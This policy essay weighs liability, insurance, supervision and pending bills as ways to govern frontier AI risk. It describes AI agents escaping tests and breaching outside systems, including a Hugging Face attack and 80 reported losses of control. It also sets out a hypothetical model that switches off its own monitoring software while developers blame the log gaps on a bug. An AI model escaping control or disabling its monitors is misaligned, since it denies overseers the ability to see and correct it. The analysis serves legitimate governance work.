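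Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made this argument in a series of papers and essays. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) answered three writers who thought lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until officials wrote proper regulations. He argued that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers put other people at risk. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil and Arnold (2025) commented on a draft of the expert report that later shaped SB 53. They wrote that liability grows automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which often know best which ones are worth the cost. They would let developers and their customers divide liability by contract, except for harm to people outside the contract, who never had a chance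 to negotiate.

### What a claimant has to prove

Tort law lets people sue over harm that others do to them, as Weil explains in AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Three tort rules matter most here.

| Rule | When a developer is liable | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It harms someone by failing to take reasonable care | The developer owed the claimant a duty of care and fell short of it, and this caused the harm |
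| Strict liability | Its abnormally dangerous activity harms someone, however careful it was | The activity counts as abnormally dangerous and caused the harm |
| Public nuisance | It unreasonably interferes with something the public shares, such as health or safety | The interference affects a community or a considerable number of people, and outweighs the conduct's social value; a private claimant usually also needs a special injury of its own |

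Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and jams a freight company's scheduling system for a week, costing the company $50 million. To prove negligence, the freight company has to find out how the developer ran the test and persuade a court that a careful developer would have run it differently. That is hard when only a handful of companies run such tests and all may run them badly.

Under strict liability, the freight company could claim compensation without finding the mistake. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where victims can claim compensation even if the person responsible took reasonable precautions. If courts accepted the comparison, a developer would have a reason to consider precautions that courts don't know about, and to ask whether a test was worth running at all. For now, American law mostly requires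 proof of negligence. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil is "highly confident" about his description of current law but acknowledges that his proposals for changing it are much more controversial.

The threat of a lawsuit can also give a company a motive to ignore safety problems. In a negligence case, an engineer's email about a weak sandbox may be the claimant's best evidence, so the company's lawyers may prefer that nobody write it. Strict liability weakens this motive, because the company pays whether or not the email exists. Trout likewise argues that no-fault rules leave companies less room to use legal tactics to avoid paying, which insurers have sometimes helped them do.

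### When nobody could pay

The threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. In his essay for Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the toll might be two million. If the system killed everyone, no one would be left to bring a claim, judge it or pay it. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. If he is right, ordinary damages leave most of that harm out of a developer's calculations.

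Weil's remedy is to make developers pay for a catastrophe before it happens, through punitive damages. Courts usually award these on top of compensation to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would have courts also award them when a company's AI causes a smaller, compensable harm in a way that shows the company was risking a catastrophe. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". The breach looks like the kind of case Weil has in mind.

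Suppose the test that harmed the freight company also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 billion. If one in ten such tests leads to a compensable accident, the court should add $10 billion to the $50 million in compensation, since a 10% chance of paying $10 billion also has an expected cost of $1 billion.

Suppose a $100 million safeguard would halve the chances of both the accident and the catastrophe. If the developer had to pay only compensation, the safeguard would save it an average of $2.5 million in damages, so it would not buy the safeguard. With punitive damages, the average saving would be $502.5 million, and it would.

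These sums depend on a probability that nobody knows. If one expert witness puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at one in a million, the right award is either $100 billion or $100 million, and a jury would have to choose. The award also grows as compensable accidents become rarer. If they happen one time in 1,000, it reaches $1 trillion, which would bankrupt most developers and bring back the problem Weil set out to solve. Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that some dangers may give no warning, so no court would ever have a case in which to award the damages. He also thinks courts couldn't hold a leading lab responsible for harm that results when its progress pushes rivals to race.

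A company might also respond by preventing only the small accidents. Suppose a $100 million patch halves the chance of accidents like the one at the freight company but does nothing about the catastrophe. If courts keep awarding $10 billion, the developer saves $502.5 million by buying a patch that is worth $2.5 million to everyone else. A well-informed court would raise the award to $20 billion, removing almost all of the saving, but the court would first have to realise that the larger danger remained. In reply to a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted that companies might prevent the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophe. He therefore wants the award to depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk.

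Trout, who now works for an AI insurance company, raised further objections in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). He thinks the damages Weil proposes may violate the constitutional right to due process and would require a major change in tort law. The award in the example is 200 times the compensation, and Weil himself says that American law greatly limits punitive damages. Trout also doubts that courts could easily find smaller harms that track the catastrophic risk, or that developers would learn much about what to fix from such an award.

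Trout would rather have the government act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a premium based on its risk. The developer in the example would pay $1 billion before the test, instead of facing a one-in-ten chance of paying $10 billion after it. Because the developer pays in advance, the charge would work even for a danger that gave no warning. No government could pay out after an extinction, so for that risk, as Trout acknowledges, the premium would be a tax on dangerous activity. Officials would have to estimate the same unknown probability as a jury, but they could employ specialists and revise the estimate as they learned more.

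### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance can make people careless. A driver whose insurer pays for every dent has less reason to park carefully, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout asks when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can inspect a company, charge it more if its precautions are poor, or refuse to cover it until they improve. It can also make the company pay the first part of any loss.

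Some insurers go further and pay for safety research. Car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. A post for the Institute for Law & AI explains why, using fire insurance as an example. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, but its owner gains nothing from that. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood does, so it has more reason to pay for fireproofing. In the same way, an insurer that covered every frontier developer would gain from safety research that any one of them might consider too expensive.

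Insurers have also failed at this. Trout's examples include insurers that set prices too low to win customers, and others that encouraged companies to comply superficially or hide information. He expects insurance to help most with rare, severe accidents that hurt strangers, because customers already push companies to prevent many other accidents.

A company that a catastrophe would bankrupt gains little by insuring against damage it could never have paid for, even though such companies need this insurance most. Trout concludes that governments would have to make cover compulsory, and he cites evidence from environmental accidents that such mandates can improve safety. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) notice of a talk he gave. Weil and Arnold warn that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company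 that nobody can sue has little to insure against.

A mandate can also fail because of what the policies don't cover. Trout thinks developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. A developer could have plenty of insurance and still have no cover for an agent that shut down a power grid. Insurers have also begun to write exclusions specifically for AI. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single error. If the limit is $5 million and one error leads to 50 lawsuits, that is the most the insurer pays for all of them.

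Developers' actual insurance cover appears to be small. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing an October 2025 Financial Times report, put OpenAI's insurance for emerging AI risks at about $300 million. That is 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout treats as the maximum commercial insurers could cover for one company. OpenAI was considering using investors' money instead, which would not subject the company to inspection by an outside insurer. Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be able to cover a catastrophic incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Trout puts the surplus of all American property and casualty insurers at around $1.1 trillion, about a ninth of the $10 trillion catastrophe in the example.

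Insurers would also struggle to set a price. They usually rely on past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists several tests of an insurable risk, including that losses happen by chance, that their probability and severity can be assessed, and that the largest possible loss is limited. If an insurer can say only that the annual chance of a $20 billion loss is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the break-even annual premium could be anywhere from $20 million to $200 million. The insurer with the lowest estimate would offer the lowest price and win the business, and years would probably pass before a loss cast doubt on that estimate.

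Trout's proposed mandate would avoid some of these problems. It would cover only catastrophic risks and encourage the few major developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which belongs to its policyholders. With no competitor, the insurer would have less reason to underprice the risk, and its members would have a stake in one another's precautions. They might also agree to hold one another to lax standards. Trout would forbid pure captives, insurers that belong to the one company they cover, because a developer with a captive is mostly insuring itself.

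*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues for a cap on what developers owe. It borrows a rule from nuclear power under which the developer alone is liable, regardless of fault, up to a limit. The limit makes the risk small enough to insure. A company's assets already limit what it can pay, so the cap is less of a favour to developers than it may seem.

Two other proposals would involve rivals and investors. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which developers would share the cost of a rival's catastrophe, giving each a reason to monitor the others and share safety technology. This is one of the few liability proposals aimed directly at the race between developers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose some or all of the money if a defined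 disaster happened. Regulators could require such a bond before licensing a developer.

### Insurers as referees

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes insurance to address the problem of auditors who depend on the companies they judge. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed private verifiers. Connecticut passed a law this spring for a trial of up to five verifiers, whose approval would help a company defend itself in court. Under such schemes, developers would typically choose and pay the verifier. A verifier that approves a dangerous developer still collects its fee, whereas an insurer that covers one may have to pay for the damage.

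But an insurer also wants the developer's business, and it can lose no more than the policy's limit. If that limit is $20 billion, the insurer has good reason to inspect the developer closely, but no financial reason to treat a $10 trillion disaster as worse than a $20 billion one. Trout replies that precautions against large accidents should also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. A correlation seems more likely for an agent that escapes its developer's control than for a danger that gives no warning until it is too late.

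### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 others whom the state may name later. The suit relies on two older laws.

The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and allowed agents into other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance. California argues that unsafe testing could harm businesses, public bodies and ordinary internet users more than it benefits society.

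In the complaint, California Attorney General Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during experiments while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control, and that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He also alleges similar attacks on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases of health information. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement that appears in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

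The state wants the court to make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, Engadget reported. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property gained through unfair competition, surrender profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers as one violation by a single defendant. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

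OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singled the company out. Pusateri also told the Associated Press that since the breach OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. No court has ruled on any of the state's claims.

The case is mixed evidence that liability makes companies look for danger. Both laws applied to OpenAI before July, but they did not lead it to stop the test in time. It searched much harder after the breach, when it faced investigators as well as bad publicity. But the state alleges that the company then refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. A company that may have to pay for each incident has a reason to find and fix the causes, but also a reason to withhold information about the incidents.

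Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, went further than other claimants on November 12, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing or deploying new models. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the groups say the danger has forced them to divert resources from other work. This claim may help them show that they were injured themselves.

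Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A judge who granted that order would have to decide what counts as proof of alignment, with no technical staff and only the evidence the two sides chose to present.

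## The case for a regulator that can stop a model

A government agency could hire the technical staff that a court lacks, and it could act before anyone got hurt. A private evaluator sees only what its contract allows, and a private auditor can't prevent a release. A legislature can give agency officials the right to read a company's records and delay a release, whether or not the company agrees.

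A regulator can also bind a developer's rivals. A firm that pays for a safeguard loses less business if its competitors have to pay for it too. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, made a similar argument in October against relying on voluntary promises. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes him as saying there was "too much of a collective action problem" across the global industry. Federal oversight is a limited remedy for that problem, since an American agency can't give orders to a developer in China.

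### Supervision and licensing

Peter Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that governments should supervise companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Supervision gives officials a continuing power to gather information and wide discretion over how to respond. Under an ordinary rule, by contrast, a company must do something specific, and an inspector checks whether it did.

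In early July 2026, OpenAI was about to restart the cyber tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. No rule covered that decision, but a supervisor reading OpenAI's incident records could have asked to see the agents' messages and told OpenAI not to restart the tests until someone had explained the messages. The supervisor might also have missed the warning, as OpenAI's own leaders did.

Giving supervisors discretion is risky because they can have real power and little accountability, although Wills thinks they often use that power well. He would allow supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than this risk, and supervision could work.

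Frontier AI seems to meet the first condition fairly well. Disclosure laws depend on what developers notice, and damages can't deter a company from causing a disaster that would leave nobody to sue it. The second condition depends on how large the danger is, so someone who agrees with Trump that the warnings are a hoax won't accept it. The third is the most doubtful, because it requires officials to understand the models well enough to use their discretion wisely.

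A common scale of danger would give officials less room for arbitrary decisions. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes one based on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal agencies would have six months to publish the levels and the safeguards each one requires, and examiners would work inside the companies. The paper notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in weapons factories to catch problems before a weapon misfires.

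A supervised developer can go ahead until officials tell it to stop, whereas a developer that needs a licence has to wait for their approval. If an agency has ten models to examine and time for only six, the other four are released unexamined under supervision but stay off the market under licensing. Licensing therefore protects the public better when the agency is short of staff, but the shortage then delays developers and their customers.

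A government can license a model's release and then supervise its use. It can also require a licence earlier, such as before training or before a company's own staff start using the model. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023.

### Powers that governments already have

No federal law requires an American developer to get a frontier model approved before release. On June 2, 2026, Trump issued an executive order asking developers for early access to their models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the resulting reviews as voluntary. The reviews focus on cybersecurity, so a model could do well in a review and still be dangerous in other ways.

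The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the federal body that specialises in evaluating AI. The Biden administration launched it as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025. Congress has never formally authorised it, so it has no statutory power to make a developer hand over a model.

The arrangement may be less voluntary in practice than it sounds. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic halted access to two of its models on June 12, ten days after the order, because of export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. After this, a developer may hesitate to refuse officials an early look at its next model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article for the newsletter Transformer,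 that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

The United States may already have something like licensing, but without the protections a statute could provide. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, not how safe a developer's model has to be, and an informal review gives a company no clear decision to appeal.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. But the developer doesn't need the Commission's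 permission to release the model.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and examine a model itself, through its source code if necessary, and to appoint outside experts to help. If it has serious concerns, it can ask the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and it can fine a developer that refuses. These powers are considerable, but they mostly cover what companies sell in Europe, so a developer could still use a withdrawn model for research inside its San Francisco offices.

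### From SB 1047 to Newsom's panel

California came close to creating a stronger regulator in 2024. SB 1047 would have banned the release or use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would also have required audits and a way to shut models down, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

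The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several state bills shifted from liability towards transparency after the controversy over SB 1047. But on November 18, 2026, Newsom released expert recommendations that revived much of the approach he had rejected. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the experts wanted the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Developers would need a proven way to contain and shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

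The experts also wanted California to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, a power SB 1047 would not have given it. One of them, Gillian Hadfield, helped design the system of licensed private regulators described earlier. Newsom has already signed two related bills, SB 813 on independent verifiers and AB 1405 on a register of auditors. The power to shut down a model would need new legislation. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will have to decide whether to sign it.

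### The bills before Congress

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have made developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have had to provide code, training data and model weights on request.

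The Hugging Face breach led to several more proposals. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it without his formal support. In October, Anthropic privately circulated its own draft bill. Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, followed in the first week of December.

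| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model, and on what ground | Internal use and self-improvement | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary, if a release seems unacceptably dangerous | Tests before internal use; CAISI can limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, by refusing the approval a model needs before release | The approval is for release; no direct limit on self-improvement | Stronger ones survive |
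| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government; the July text lets the Commerce Secretary act on an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The July text lets orders cover internal use; the revision adds disclosure and audits of self-improvement | Stronger ones survive; weaker ones give way |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request, if there is a near-term risk above a set level of harm | Only a judge could suspend internal use; no direct limit on self-improvement | Overrides some |

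The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". A law with a shorter reporting deadline but smaller fines could be hard to classify.

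Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three congressional bills and the first to deal directly with the pace of self-improvement. Under the bill, CAISI could require a developer to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research, which would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated research. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

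FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version would give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

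A company that defied the order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. A year of defiance would cost up to $3.65 billion if a court counted one violation a day. A rich company might pay that to stay ahead, but its executives would probably be less willing to risk prosecution.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is weaker on what counts as safe enough. Verifiers would assess whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Suppose a model had expected benefits of $1 trillion and a 1% chance of causing a $50 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $500 billion, so the model could pass. Many people would object to a private company taking that gamble with their lives, and there is no agreed dollar value for extinction.

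Only "very large" developers would need a verifier, meaning companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which would be a problem if better algorithms let smaller companies build equally dangerous models.

Anthropic's draft sets a high bar for intervention. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above the casualty and damage thresholds in California's SB 53, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than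 FRONTIER, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in a law that is hard to use against it, but it also has some reason to want a judge involved. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February, four months before the export controls halted its models, so Anthropic may reasonably worry that officials would use a safety power to punish it.

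Amodei went further than his company's draft in an essay on November 30. He proposed that companies assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and that the government be able to block models it considers unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reported that he also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to train its successors, so researchers would have more time for safety tests and security work. A 90-day wait could lengthen the time between generations from four months to seven, though the effect would be smaller if the developer could do much of the work on the next model during the wait.

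Some legislators think a slower pace isn't enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligence" permanently. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes their summary as covering systems that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that could dominate humans. Amodei opposes a ban because he thinks authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

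Any order to stop a model also depends on the developer being able to carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems.

### One model under two bills

Suppose a developer finishes a model on April 20. It plans to let the model do AI research inside the company from May 1 and to release it on June 15. In about three of every 1,000 long tasks, the model switches off the software that monitors it. The company's staff have noticed a few gaps in their logs and blamed a bug.

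Suppose the government's standards under SAFE forbid a model from disabling its monitoring, and the next periodic review under Anthropic's draft ends on June 10.

| Date | Anthropic's draft | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 to 30 | No outside evaluator examines the model | Government evaluators test the model and catch it switching off the monitor |
| May 1 | The model starts doing AI research | The model doesn't meet the standard, so the developer has to fix it first |
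| June 10 | Evaluators finish their review and report the fault to the company | Evaluators test the repaired model again |
| June 13 | Deadline for telling the Commerce Department, if the evaluators consider the risk imminent | The Commerce Secretary can block the release if the fault remains |
| June 15 | The company can release the model unless a judge has suspended it | The company can release the model if it now meets the standard |

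Under Anthropic's draft, the model has six weeks to work on its successors before any outsider sees the fault. The Commerce Department then has two days to persuade a judge that a model that has hurt nobody could soon kill 50 people. The judge may well refuse, and given the evidence, might be right to do so under the draft's own standard. Under SAFE, a failed test is enough to hold the model back, without officials having to predict a disaster.

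FRONTIER's July text would fall between the two. The verifier would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue a provisional order without asking a judge first. But the Secretary would need to believe a catastrophe was close, which is hard to show from a few gaps in a log.

The SAFE column assumes that the evaluators catch the fault. If they run 200 long tasks, they have about a 45% chance of seeing it at least once. To raise that chance to 95%, they would need about 1,000 tasks, and they would also need the skill to recognise that the gap in the log wasn't a bug. The developer's own records could help them, which is one reason to put evaluators inside the company.

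### Expertise, mistakes and delay

The shortage of skilled people is the most practical objection to a powerful regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on one blueprint for compulsory testing, warns that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. The agency would need enough skilled staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release, and developers can usually pay such staff far more.

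However, the institute counts only about five frontier developers, and thinks that at that scale government testing could be set up faster than a new industry of private assessors and be more independent. A draft House bill in June would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. If CAISI spent all of it on those five developers, each would get $20 million of scrutiny a year, well above the several million that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their most demanding audits. CAISI would have other work to do, and finding experts takes time even with money, but $100 million a year is small for a national government.

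MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on private verifiers instead, which brings back the problem of who picks and pays them. FRONTIER's July text partly addresses this by giving verifiers a good reason to document the problems they find. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer didn't make.

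Even skilled officials will sometimes stop a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Suppose ten of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches half of them but also flags a tenth of the safe ones. It would stop five dangerous models and 99 safe ones, or about 20 false alarms for each catch. If each delay costs society $20 billion, catching one dangerous model costs a little over $400 billion.

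Even at a cost of about $400 billion, stopping a dangerous model that might cause a $50 trillion catastrophe is worth it if the chance of that catastrophe is above about 0.8%. This assumes that the developer fixes the fault during the delay. If the agency holds a model for two months and then allows its release unchanged, the public pays for the delay and gets very little safety. The test also missed five dangerous models, so approved models still need scrutiny.

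These figures support a quick first test followed by a more careful one, so that most safe models wait days instead of months. They also support orders that expire, as FRONTIER's would, because an official who has to justify an order again after 90 days can't forget about a model that turned out to be safe.

A bigger problem may be that most of SAFE would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait" given the pace of AI. If Trump signed it on July 1, 2027, most of its rules would start on January 1, 2029, after the race in Gan's model would be over.

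SAFE's sponsors can reply in part that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. But without evaluators inside the company, the Secretary would have to rely on the developer, a whistleblower or a victim for evidence. In the Hugging Face breach, that evidence came after the attack. Congress could shorten the gap by making the existing voluntary reviews compulsory while officials write the full rules. FRONTIER's July text is somewhat faster. It allows 180 days for writing its main rules and a year before developers must first publish safety frameworks and hire auditors.

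Officials can't use any of these powers until a bill passes. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but that the 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes needed to override a veto would be much harder to find. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Trump keeps opposing binding rules, overriding his veto will take the votes of 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat votes for the bill.

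## The case for pressure from voters, employees and investors

Republicans in Congress are more likely to defy Trump over AI if they expect their voters to punish them for backing him. People who favour outside pressure therefore start with public attention, since legislators rarely pass strong laws on subjects their voters ignore. They also argue that developers always need customers, staff and capital, and may change their conduct to keep them long before a law requires it.

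Political scientists have studied both pressure through government and pressure on companies directly. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), argued that a new law becomes likely when officials recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood favours action, all at the same time. He called this moment a policy window and thought it usually closed quickly. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) looked at how sudden events such as oil spills and earthquakes can open one. David Baron, who studied business and politics, used the term "private politics" for campaigns that target a company directly instead of asking the government to act. Such a campaign can succeed without majority support if the company expects resisting to cost more than giving in.

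By December 2026, Congress had much of what Kingdon thought a new law needs. The Hugging Face breach had made the problem hard to deny, and members had several bills ready. Wiblin thinks the breach and the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon built more support for action than any other events. The political mood is harder to judge, because Democrats won their large majorities in an election about many things besides AI.

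### What voters were worried about

In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress (23% "crucial" and 33% "major"), according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* gives the same numbers from NBC's exit poll but says the question was about data centers alone. Under either wording, a voter who hates the noise from a nearby data center and a voter who fears extinction could give the same answer.

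The 56% also doesn't show how AI ranked against other issues, because voters could call several things a major factor. In an exit poll that CBS News (2026) published, about nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to pick one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash against Republicans.

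Voters were wary of AI in general. Two-thirds told NBC's pollsters that it would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Wiblin reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, and that four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. But people who hold these opinions may not vote based on them.

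*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports on an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% of whom opposed a data center in their community. Asked to explain why in their own words, opponents most often cited environmental damage (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), distrust of AI or its industry (13%) and utility bills (10%). One person in the third group wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment". Extinction wasn't among the main reasons, but few people would mention it when asked about a data center, so the survey doesn't measure how many fear it.

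Voters may also treat data centers as a proxy for AI as a whole, since they are one of the few parts of the industry a town can vote on. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent voters' fear "about being replaced by AI". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) supports a connection, reporting that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a data center nearby, while those who thought it would help were more open to one.

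### Which worries reach a safety decision

Most of the remedies a legislator could choose to satisfy worried voters wouldn't change how a developer tests its models. The table gives examples of what politicians have proposed for each worry.

| Worry | Proposed remedies | What would change at a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Power, water and noise from data centers | Disclosure of energy and water use, protection for electricity customers, local bans | Where it can add computing power, how fast and at what cost |
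| Jobs | A fund for retraining workers | Perhaps its costs |
| Children | Rules for chatbots | How its public products treat young users |
| Loss of control or extinction | Independent audits, emergency shutdowns, a ban on superintelligence | Which models it may train, use or release |

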